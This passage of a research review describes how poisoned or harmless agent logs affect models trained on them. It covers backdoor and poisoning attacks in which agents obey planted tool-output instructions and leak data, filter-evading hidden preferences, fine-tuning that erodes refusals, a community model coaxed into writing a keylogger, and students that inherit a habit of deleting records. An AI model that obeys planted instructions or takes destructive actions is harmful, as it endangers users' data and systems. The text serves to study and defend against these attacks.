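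The threshold was higher for an agent that browsed websites. Among about 45,000 recorded steps, 225 poisoned steps were the fewest that had any effect, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned shop sessions, the attack worked over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47% of the time on one with 3 billion.

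Boisvert and colleagues also planted hostile instructions in the output of a tool that seemed to keep compliance records. The agent generating the training sessions sometimes obeyed them, which affected 200 of the 4,000 sessions. The student model obeyed the same instructions 17% of the time before fine-tuning and every time afterwards. In the web version, the rate rose from 41% to 92%.

The fine-tuned model also completed 44% of the shop tasks, up from 23%, so a developer would have had good reason to keep the data. Computing the loss only on the assistant's tokens would stop the student from learning to repeat the hostile text, but the student would still train on the agent's obedient reply, so the poison would remain. Deleting every session that contains hostile text could discard useful examples, because a session in which the agent notices the text and ignores it might teach the student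 to do the same.

### Advertising and false claims

A poisoned model can also mislead people without any trigger. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues planted biases such as product advertisements in a teacher model. With 25 poisoned examples, or 0.25% of its training data, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time on the chosen task. A student trained on the teacher's answers did so 76.9% of the time. An open collection could pass on a bias in the same way if someone trained a model on poisoned logs and other people then published their sessions with it.

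Checking that the answers are correct may not catch poisoned examples. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) left the questions and correct answers alone and changed only the written reasoning between them. Poisoning the reasoning in chemistry examples could produce biased recommendations about online privacy. The attack succeeded over 70% of the time, and scores on three standard tests of reasoning rose by 10% to 15%.

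This attack suits public reasoning datasets better than genuine Claude Code sessions, whose reasoning is encrypted. But because encryption makes readable reasoning scarce, a fabricated session that included it could look especially valuable to someone training a model.

An attacker may not even need to write the replies, because some companies train their models on users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who could only send prompts and vote on the replies. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were malicious. On questions with two possible answers, the trained model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%, and its preference for false financial news rose from 34% to 81%.

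The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It repeated the false claims only 16% of the time, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious. But insecure code appeared in 60% of its answers to open coding questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a bad behavior the model already has than to teach it a new fact. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a similar gap.

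In that 2026 paper, models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training examples but gave such answers to new prompts only some of the time.

### Poison that survives filtering

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a developer could filter out a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. They had a model with that preference write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed any answer that seemed related to the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. The method builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's output even though the output shows no visible sign of the trait.

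They then tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a reviewing model received a full description of the attack and its target. In another, a model reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the planted favourite when asked for its favourite, after training on the resulting data. For comparison, it includes a version of the data with a random 10% removed.

| Planted favourite | Random 10% removed | Filtered by the briefed model | Every answer reworded |
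|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The main filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers but caught every example of a cruder attack that inserted an odd trigger word. Rewording reduced the preference most but rarely came close to removing it.

This attack is less alarming for a merged collection than for the datasets in the table, which were entirely poisoned. The effect depends on the share of poisoned data, so one volunteer among hundreds would probably achieve little. Someone who supplied a whole dataset, such as a large set of sessions from a model that is no longer available, would have a much better chance of succeeding.

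Poisoned examples can also expose other contributors' data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 ordinary ones. The share of other people's questions they could recover almost word for word from the trained model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The best filter scored only 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of the poison it catches with how often the examples it flags are actually poisoned.

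This poses little risk to DataClaw's contributors, because their prompts are already public. The risk is greater for people whose logs a company keeps private but uses to train a model that anyone can query. In the main experiments, the training loss included the users' questions as well as the answers, which is the default in a common fine-tuning tool.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

Researchers carried out all of these attacks in their own experiments. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training, and Boisvert and colleagues used simulated shops and websites.

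The two groups also got different results when they continued training on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the correct behaviour, with questions in German and answers in English. After 100 of these, the backdoor worked in fewer than 30% of tests. General clean data removed a backdoor from Llama almost completely, but only after about 100,000 examples. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor still worked over 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from a simulated airline and the rest showing general tool use. A shop agent's backdoor also remained intact after three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

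These results are compatible. Boisvert and colleagues used far fewer clean examples than the Llama test did, and none of their clean examples corrected the planted behaviour. In their fine-tuning test, half of the starting model's training data had been poisoned. Later training seems to help most when the developer already knows what to correct, and a victim of a hidden backdoor usually doesn't.

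An attacker also can't be sure that a trainer will use the poisoned sessions. *SWE-Together*, for example, turned fewer than 1% of the sessions it drew on into test tasks. At that rate, an attacker would have to contribute more than 10,000 poisoned sessions to have 100 selected by a trainer who chose at random. But trainers don't choose at random, and an attacker who knew their criteria could write sessions to meet them.

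Even then, the attacker gains from a backdoor only if people use the trained model for something valuable and the trigger reaches the model. A hobbyist's small coding model may not be worth poisoning.

Open data also has the advantage that anyone can inspect it. Once someone discovers a trigger, people can search every public copy for it, which outsiders can't do with a company's private logs. But they can't remove the trigger from models already trained on the data.

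### Which defences could help

Requiring contributors to identify themselves would make it easier to remove everything a dishonest one submitted, but it would also discourage some honest people, especially those who worry about what their sessions reveal. A provider could sign each session to prove that its model wrote the replies, which would expose a small model's work labelled as Claude's. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that signatures and records of origin do not establish that behaviour is safe. A genuine Claude session in which the agent obeyed a hostile web page would still have a valid signature.

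Limits on each contributor look more promising because the shop experiment showed a sharp threshold. Reducing poisoned sessions from 100 to 80 almost eliminated the effect, so a limit could work without stopping every bad session. With a limit of 25 sessions per account, an attacker would need four accounts to supply 100 sessions and ten to supply 250. That would be inconvenient but not difficult, given the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation. The limit would also exclude almost all of the nearly 2,900 SWE-chat sessions from Entire's own repository, and Trace Commons could not enforce it for anonymous donors.

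Automatic review did poorly in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Of four models designed to detect harmful content, the best caught fewer than 8% of the directly poisoned shop sessions and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones. One of the four caught 69% of the hostile instructions in web pages with no false alarms, but it still missed more than 370 poisoned steps, and 225 were enough to have some effect.

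Boisvert and colleagues argue that such tools fail because they judge each step separately, while an action is often harmful only in context. For example, sending a customer's details to a server may be part of the job. A maintainer who reads the whole session could notice that nobody asked for the details to be sent, which gives Trace Commons' method an advantage, at least while the collection is small. The method would help much less against a hidden preference that leaves nothing suspicious in the text. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing wrong in their samples, though they did not formally test human reviewers.

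Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worth doing. It would defeat an attacker who uploaded one session 100 times, and it would keep a poisoned session from being counted more than once if several derivative datasets had copied it. It would do little against an attacker who used a model to write many versions of a session with different details.

Developers can also test the finished model, but they can't try every possible trigger. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly about preferences, and a judging model found something odd in every test of an ordinary poisoned model and in 30% of tests of a clean one. The method worked much less well on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. Boisvert and colleagues tried a tool that looks for unusual patterns inside the model. It caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks, which makes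 it useless in practice.

Since none of these tests can rule out a backdoor, developers who train an agent on strangers' sessions should also restrict what it can do. Blocking connections to unknown servers would have stopped the data leaks in the shop experiment, but it would not stop an agent from deleting records or emailing them through an approved account, so a person should have to approve those actions first.

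## Fine-tuning experiments: whether refusals survive

Fine-tuning on conversation logs can make a model less safe even if nobody has tampered with the logs. Most exchanges in a typical collection are harmless, but training on them can still change how often the model refuses harmful requests. Whether the model becomes more or less cautious depends largely on how cautious it was before training.

### Two starting points

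Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often a model gave unsafe answers before and after it was trained as an assistant. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, which Ai2 released at every stage of training. The base model, not yet trained as an assistant, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the rate was 3.0%. On a second test set, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8%.

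The gain depends on what the examples contain. Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an earlier training mix that combined WildChat conversations with examples chosen for safety. When the developers left out the safety examples, the model's average safety score fell and most other skills stayed about the same. Leaving out WildChat slightly weakened most skills. Vicuna, which also started from a base model, learned some caution from the refusals in ShareGPT's conversations.

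Volunteers now often start from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Aglawe's Parable, for example, is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Fable 5 sessions. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B complied with only 3.1% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning such a model can therefore make it only slightly more cautious, but could make it much less so.

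### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that assistants became less safe after fine-tuning on popular, harmless sets of instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations can weaken the student's refusals, partly because the loss counts only the replies in the training data. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the student would refuse one. But the student uses the same weights for every reply, so training it to answer questions about recipes can also change how it answers a question about bombs.

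In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After they trained it on 1,600 examples from the Alpaca dataset of general instructions, its answer to the same request began with "Plan the heist". It still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems instead.

Cao and colleagues repeated this kind of training with seven assistants and five harmless datasets, three times for each combination. The table shows how often compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

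| Training data | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Compliance by Qwen3-8B, the model Parable started from, rose from 3.1% to between 23% and 34% after training on any of the first three datasets. These runs used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. When Cao and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead, compliance reached 41% to 71%.

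Published coding sessions differ from all five datasets. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes closer, with experiments on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks for agents. The trained models completed more ordinary tasks, but also more harmful ones, and refused less often. The same happened with closed-source models. In the web-browsing tests, the trained models were much more likely to begin carrying out a harmful request in the first words of their reply.

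### The effect of the chat format

Special markers show a chat model where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and people who train a chat model on logs normally include them. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether including the markers in training affects refusals in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned three small assistants with and without the markers on Dolly, a set of roughly 15,000 examples from employees of the software company Databricks. They then sent the models harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and a similar set, HarmBench, always with the markers.

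The table shows attack success rates before and after plain fine-tuning in the chat format.

| Model | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | SORRY-Bench before | SORRY-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18% | 22.50% | 26.72% | 28.71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.56% | 13.25% | 16.04% | 53.18% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.69% | 31.94% | 36.29% | 41.67% |

Gemma's rate more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but barely rose on HarmBench, so a developer who used only HarmBench would have missed most of the increase.

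Without the markers, Llama's and Qwen's rates stayed within about one point of their starting values on both tests, but Gemma still became less safe on both. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the chat format, so harmless training in that format can overwrite them. The models also followed instructions less well without the markers, scoring about 24, compared with 29 or 30 with them.

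Budathoki and colleagues also tried distillation with the teacher's probabilities, which raised Llama's HarmBench rate to 39.75%. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on HarmBench did slightly better than after plain fine-tuning. Published logs don't contain these probabilities, so the figures in the table are more relevant to such logs. Those figures are a rough guide, because Dolly isn't a collection of assistant logs and the experiment did not cover training on code. But people wrote Dolly's answers, so flaws copied from a teacher model can't explain why plain fine-tuning on Dolly weakened refusals.

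### Requests the student would have refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from a cleaned version of the Alpaca data. A language model scored Llama's replies to harmful requests from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for explicit help. The average score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards.

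They then reworded the 100 instructions to make the original model more likely to refuse them, but kept the same harmless answers. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four reworded versions. Training on these versions produced average harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Since only the instructions differed, the increase came from training the model to answer requests it would otherwise have refused.

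The size of the training updates helps to explain the pattern. Before choosing a word, the student gives each possible token v a score, z(v), which the software converts into a probability, q(v). The slope of the loss with respect to that score is

∂L/∂z(v) = q(v) − 1 for the token in the log, and q(v) for every other token

Training raises the score of the token in the log and lowers the others, in proportion to these slopes. Suppose that, for an ordinary request, the student assigns 90% probability to the token that opens the answer and 0.1% to the one that opens a refusal. Training on the answer raises the first token's score by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.001. For a suspicious-sounding request, the student might assign 1% to the answer token and 95% to the refusal token. Training then raises the answer token's score by 0.99 and lowers the refusal token's by 0.95, so this example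 weakens the refusal almost a thousand times as strongly as the ordinary one.

Training a model on harmless instructions that it tends to refuse does not always make it comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues inserted four alarming keywords into harmless instructions. When they put all four at the end, the original model refused 94% of the instructions, but training on them produced an attack success rate of only 5%. When they scattered the same keywords through the text, the original model refused 91%, and the attack success rate after training was 69%. They argue that a model can learn to ignore keywords that always appear in the same place, but has to become less inclined to refuse in general if the keywords could be anywhere.

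Wang and colleagues' result with the original instructions seems to conflict with that of Cao and colleagues, who trained the same Llama model on Alpaca data and found that its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to at least 34%. Wang and colleagues used fewer examples, cleaned data, different harmful requests and only one run. The number of examples is probably not the whole explanation, because a longer run on more of the cleaned data still scored only 1.13 on the same requests. Cao and colleagues' study is better evidence of how common the problem is because it covered far more models, but Wang and colleagues changed only the instructions, so their experiment better shows what makes the problem worse.

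### What this predicts for real logs

Most coding requests are ones that no assistant would refuse, so if Wang and colleagues are right, training on them should do little harm. The riskier logs show the assistant helping with something the student model would have declined, such as an authorised security test or a violent scene in a novel.

In the invented session, the agent had a good reason to look up a customer's home address. Removing the address before publication would protect the customer, but a student model that tends to refuse requests for people's addresses might still learn from the session to refuse them less often.

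Successful jailbreaks in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M are worse, because both the request and the reply are harmful. A content filter could catch many of those, but would be much less useful against legitimate requests that merely sound suspicious. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, flagged none of Wang and colleagues' reworded examples.

Sessions of this kind may be rare in a general coding collection but could make up nearly all of a collection of security work. Wang and colleagues varied the share of reworded examples in a set of 1,000. When 10% of the examples were reworded, the trained model answered 11% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, and at 100% it answered 94%. Most of the increase came after the share passed 70%. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary examples to 1,000 reworded ones reduced the harm but didn't reliably remove it, so the number of reworded examples seems to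 matter as well as their share.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that this account is incomplete. Training on Alpaca or Dolly often weakened refusals, even though assistants rarely refuse the ordinary instructions in those datasets. A collection with no suspicious requests could therefore still weaken a model's refusals somewhat.

### Learning refusals from another assistant

Adding a stronger assistant's refusals to make up for their absence from ordinary data can make the trained model less safe, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (February 2026). They sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three assistants on its replies. In a separate multilingual test, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the prompts.

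The table gives the students' attack success rates on that test.

| Student | Before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on all the replies, though the change for Llama was too small to be statistically reliable. Another model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which engaged with a sensitive request but stayed within safe limits. The boundary replies included discussions of controversial history and careful responses to role-play. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, and Gemma lost less safety than it did when trained on all the replies.

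The students probably learned from the boundary replies to engage with such requests, but not where to stop. This matters for published logs because capable assistants often give such replies, and encrypted reasoning hides how they decided what to leave out. The set of simple refusals was smaller, so students trained on it got less training. That might explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why Llama and Qwen ended up safer than before. All three students also got worse at mathematics, even when they trained only on simple refusals.

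*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the safety a student model learns from a teacher model lasts. The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its training from the beginning, partly by rewriting unsafe web pages. The student was an ordinary model of the same size. After distillation, Shang and colleagues trained the student further on harmless mathematics problems, as someone who downloaded it might.

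One version of the student learned from answers the teacher had written. Its average attack success rate rose from 0.31% to 15.47% after the mathematics training. A student given standard safety training without SafeLM ended at 14.16%. A third version wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities at each step. Its rate rose less, from 0.16% to 5.16%.

In the third method, the teacher can correct the student where the student's own answer starts to go wrong, a situation that teacher-written answers may never include. Logs published by volunteers resemble the teacher-written answers but contain even less information, because Shang and colleagues also gave the student the teacher's probabilities for those answers. A model trained on published refusals could therefore pass a safety test on release and lose much of its caution when somebody fine-tunes it again.

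### Models trained on published logs

Nobody appears to have published a controlled before-and-after safety test of a model trained on DataClaw exports, SWE-chat or the Fable 5 sessions, or of one trained only on WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues graded the quality of their WildChat model's answers but not its refusals. Zheng and colleagues measured jailbreaks against Vicuna, but Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations.

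The closest controlled comparison uses text that Claude wrote for researchers. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares two sources of training examples for Qwen3-4B. The model had an attack success rate of 11.4% after training on examples it had generated itself and 26.2% after training on examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its usefulness score was higher with Claude's examples (69.0 versus 63.7).

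Training on Claude's examples produced a less safe model than training on self-generated ones did. This may be because a model already gives its own text a high probability, so training on that text changes its weights less. The comparison does not show that Claude's examples made the model less safe than it was before any of this training.

The only direct test of a community model found so far is informal. Rork (2026), a consultant who wrote up the results with Claude, tested crow-9b, a popular model trained on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. He asked it for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. It refused weakly at first, then partly complied with a second request. When he added that he was working in an isolated lab, it wrote more than 80 lines of working code. Qwen3.5-9B, the model crow-9b's developers started from, kept refusing.

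The post concludes from one conversation, which is weak evidence, that crow-9b never had any safety training to lose, because its training examples contained no refusals. That conclusion is doubtful. If crow-9b started from a model that refused requests, the more natural explanation is that fine-tuning weakened those refusals.

These results give some support to Anthropic's prediction that models distilled from Claude would be unlikely to keep its safeguards. They also suggest that distillation is only part of the problem, since training on Dolly's human-written answers weakened refusals too.

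### Repairing the damage

The damage may be easier to repair than it appears from the attack success rates. Cao and colleagues used a simple statistical test to tell harmful from harmless requests by a model's internal activity, then applied the same test unchanged after fine-tuning. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last position before the reply, however, the typical separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The weakened models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models were less likely to refuse the harmful ones.

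This could explain why some repairs need little data. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make a temporary version that refuses everything. They then trained the original model on 100 harmful prompts to imitate this version, but only for 50 tokens associated with refusing. The average attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, whose general abilities hardly changed, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues used standard assistants, so we don't yet know whether their method can repair a model trained on published logs.

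Latif and colleagues used only 30 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, to make a reasoning model safer while largely preserving its ability in mathematics. The same Claude model scored the replies during training and in the final test, so the result may partly reflect how that model scores replies. The harmless prompts matter because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing ordinary requests. Latif and colleagues note that an earlier project added safety examples, which made models safer but also made them refuse too much.

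Developers can also protect refusals during the original fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes doing this for coding models by adding refusal to the training objective, which otherwise doesn't measure it.

### Choosing which logs to keep

People who prepare logs for training could stop deleting refusals. They may delete them because an unanswered request looks like a failed example, even if they don't want an "uncensored" model. Safety filtering can also remove refusals. The public WildChat-4.8M leaves out toxic conversations, and presumably many refusals with them. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest keeping clear refusals and being more selective about carefully worded partial answers.

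*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) removes examples according to their likely effect on the model. It calculates how each example would change a small model's weights and compares this with the changes that unsafe replies would cause. The method builds on work by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who used a similar one to find 100 harmless-looking examples that raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions.

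Reddy and colleagues applied their method to Tulu 3's 939,343 examples, which include conversations from WildChat, and removed the worst-scoring 20%. They then attacked the trained models by adding computer-generated strings of characters to harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time on a small Qwen model trained on the filtered data, compared with 47.7% when it was trained on the full set. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, the attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time, so ordinary content screening had almost no effect.

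The removed examples included a disproportionate number of simple programming tasks and failed attempts to run Python code. Agent sessions contain many of both, but Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that either makes models less safe. Even with their method, more than a third of the attacks still worked.

### Testing before release

Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model should test it and the model it was tuned from on the same harmful requests. A good score for an earlier version made with the same recipe is not enough, because results can vary between runs. When Cao and colleagues repeated runs with the same model and data, the rate at which the model complied with harmful requests differed by up to 26 percentage points. In four of the 40 combinations they tested, some runs passed their 10-point threshold and others did not.

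The other experiments show what a single quick test can miss. Gemma's results differed greatly between two sets of harmful requests, crow-9b complied fully only on the third request, and Shang and colleagues' student model became unsafe only after more training. A developer could cover these cases by using at least two test sets, adding some conversations with follow-up requests, and repeating the tests after a short round of harmless fine-tuning. Harmless requests belong in the tests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

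## Agent experiments: unsafe habits that pass through filtered data

A model that passes every refusal test can still be a careless agent, because those tests use harmful requests, and an agent that deletes the wrong database table is usually carrying out a harmless one. Anyone preparing agent sessions for training would probably remove the sessions that contain such accidents. Experiments in 2026 suggest that this filtering may not be enough, because a student model can acquire a teacher model's bad habit from sessions in which the habit never appears.

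### Owls in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, also called subliminal transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main experiment, in which Cloud's team told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect occurred with code and written reasoning too, but mainly when teacher and student started as the same model.

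A shared starting point matters because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose some of a model's weights affect both how strongly it favors owls and how often it writes the number 7. Training it to favor owls changes those weights, so it also writes slightly more 7s. A student that began as a copy of the original model can learn to write more 7s by changing the same weights, which also makes it favor owls more. In a different model, the weights that affect 7s may not affect its preference for owls.

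A simplified calculation makes the argument more precise. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be a matrix recording how much each output changes with each weight. For any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ. If a copy of the original takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

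s = η Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · s = η |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument does not apply to it.

Blank and colleagues found a similar pattern inside real models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction. The direction taken from one model, OLMo, did not help predict numbers written by another, Qwen.

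Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, which trains only added weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it by training all of a small model's weights. They also found a much weaker effect between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

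Tang and colleagues also tested how the preference is transmitted by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. A filter that checks one sequence at a time cannot detect that a number is slightly too common across thousands of sequences.

### A teacher that prefers to delete

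In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's habits can spread in the same way. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. After two passes through these examples, it chose deletion more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

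This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. It worked from 60 prompts, none of which called for deletion, and none of the plans were carried out. In one plan, it proposed using the report tool to record the results of a load test.

Next, Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe", "kill" or "clean". Across three runs of the experiment, 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans remained. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama on only the remaining plans.

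The final test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. The student could delete the account, suspend it, flag it for review or back it up. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama.

Part of that increase came from the brevity of the teacher's plans, not its bias toward deletion. These plans were about ten words long and usually contained a single action, while the original Llama wrote about 65 words and used several tools. A student trained on the short plans learns to act at once, and some of its hasty actions will be destructive.

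To separate the two effects, Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive action with a reversible one. Students of this teacher served as a "format-matched control". Another control used a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The researchers also built a test in which the agent could take up to eight turns, look things up before acting and see the results of its actions.

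| Model tested | Destructive first action, single plan | Destructive first action, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Once the agents could investigate, both controls' first actions were close to the original Llama's. The deletion teacher's student was still 20 points above the format-matched control, and this gap is the best estimate of what the student acquired from the teacher's preference itself. The gap in episodes that ended with something irreversibly destroyed was about the same, at 22.7 points.

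The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the single-plan test, the three students chose destruction 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. A developer who trained only the second student might have concluded that the filter nearly worked. The effect also appeared in larger Qwen models, where every student chose destruction more often than the model it started from. At 32 billion parameters, the average rose from 6.6% to 22.8%.

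When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students obeyed in at least 97% of trials in nearly every set-up, although in one they disobeyed in 14.1% of trials. A clear instruction not to delete anything therefore seems to help, but people don't usually think to give one for an ambiguous task.

### Why the auditor found nothing

Dang and colleagues then had a language model read every surviving plan and reject any that hinted at disposing of something. In a trial, the model caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the forbidden words. In the experiment itself, it removed only one of the 1,200 plans, which proposed purging some records and which the keyword filter had missed.

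The students trained on the audited plans still chose destructive actions 41.8% of the time. The auditor could judge only the content of each plan, which was harmless. The plans were slightly milder than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that only copied the visible choices would have become more cautious.

One possible explanation is that the filter itself creates a signal. The deletion teacher mentioned destruction on some harmless tasks more than others, so only 22 to 52 of the 60 prompts survived filtering in the main experiment. A student might learn something from which tasks are missing, and an auditor reading one plan at a time could not notice the gaps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the larger models, where the filter removed little. Dang and colleagues could not find what in the data transmits the habit.

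### How the effect grows with the teacher's flaw

The deletion teacher was extreme, and few people would use such an agent for ordinary work. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested milder flaws in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals to different degrees by altering its internal activity while it answered 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained a student, built on the same model, on each set of answers and sent the teachers and students 100 harmful requests.

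The table shows how many of those requests each model complied with.

| Weakening of refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues summarise each result as a transfer ratio, which is the student's increase divided by the teacher's. At the strongest setting, the ratio was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals. Qwen's student became less safe even when its teacher was only moderately compromised, so a trainer can't assume that a slightly flawed teacher is harmless.

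The comparison with students of unaltered teachers rules out ordinary fine-tuning damage as the main cause. It is less certain that the transfer was subliminal, because König and colleagues discarded garbled answers but did not check the rest for visible differences, such as fewer warnings, that a student could have copied.

### How close this comes to published sessions

Unlike in crowdsourced training, the researchers deliberately gave the teachers flaws, and most students started from the same model as their teacher. Published sessions come mainly from Claude and GPT models. In SWE-chat, for example, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded author, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. The weights of these models are not public, so volunteers who train on the sessions have to start from another company's model, as Parable's developer did with Qwen.

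Dang and colleagues' test across model families was inconclusive. When a Llama teacher trained Qwen students, the rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but in one of the three students it fell to 3.6%, well below where it started.

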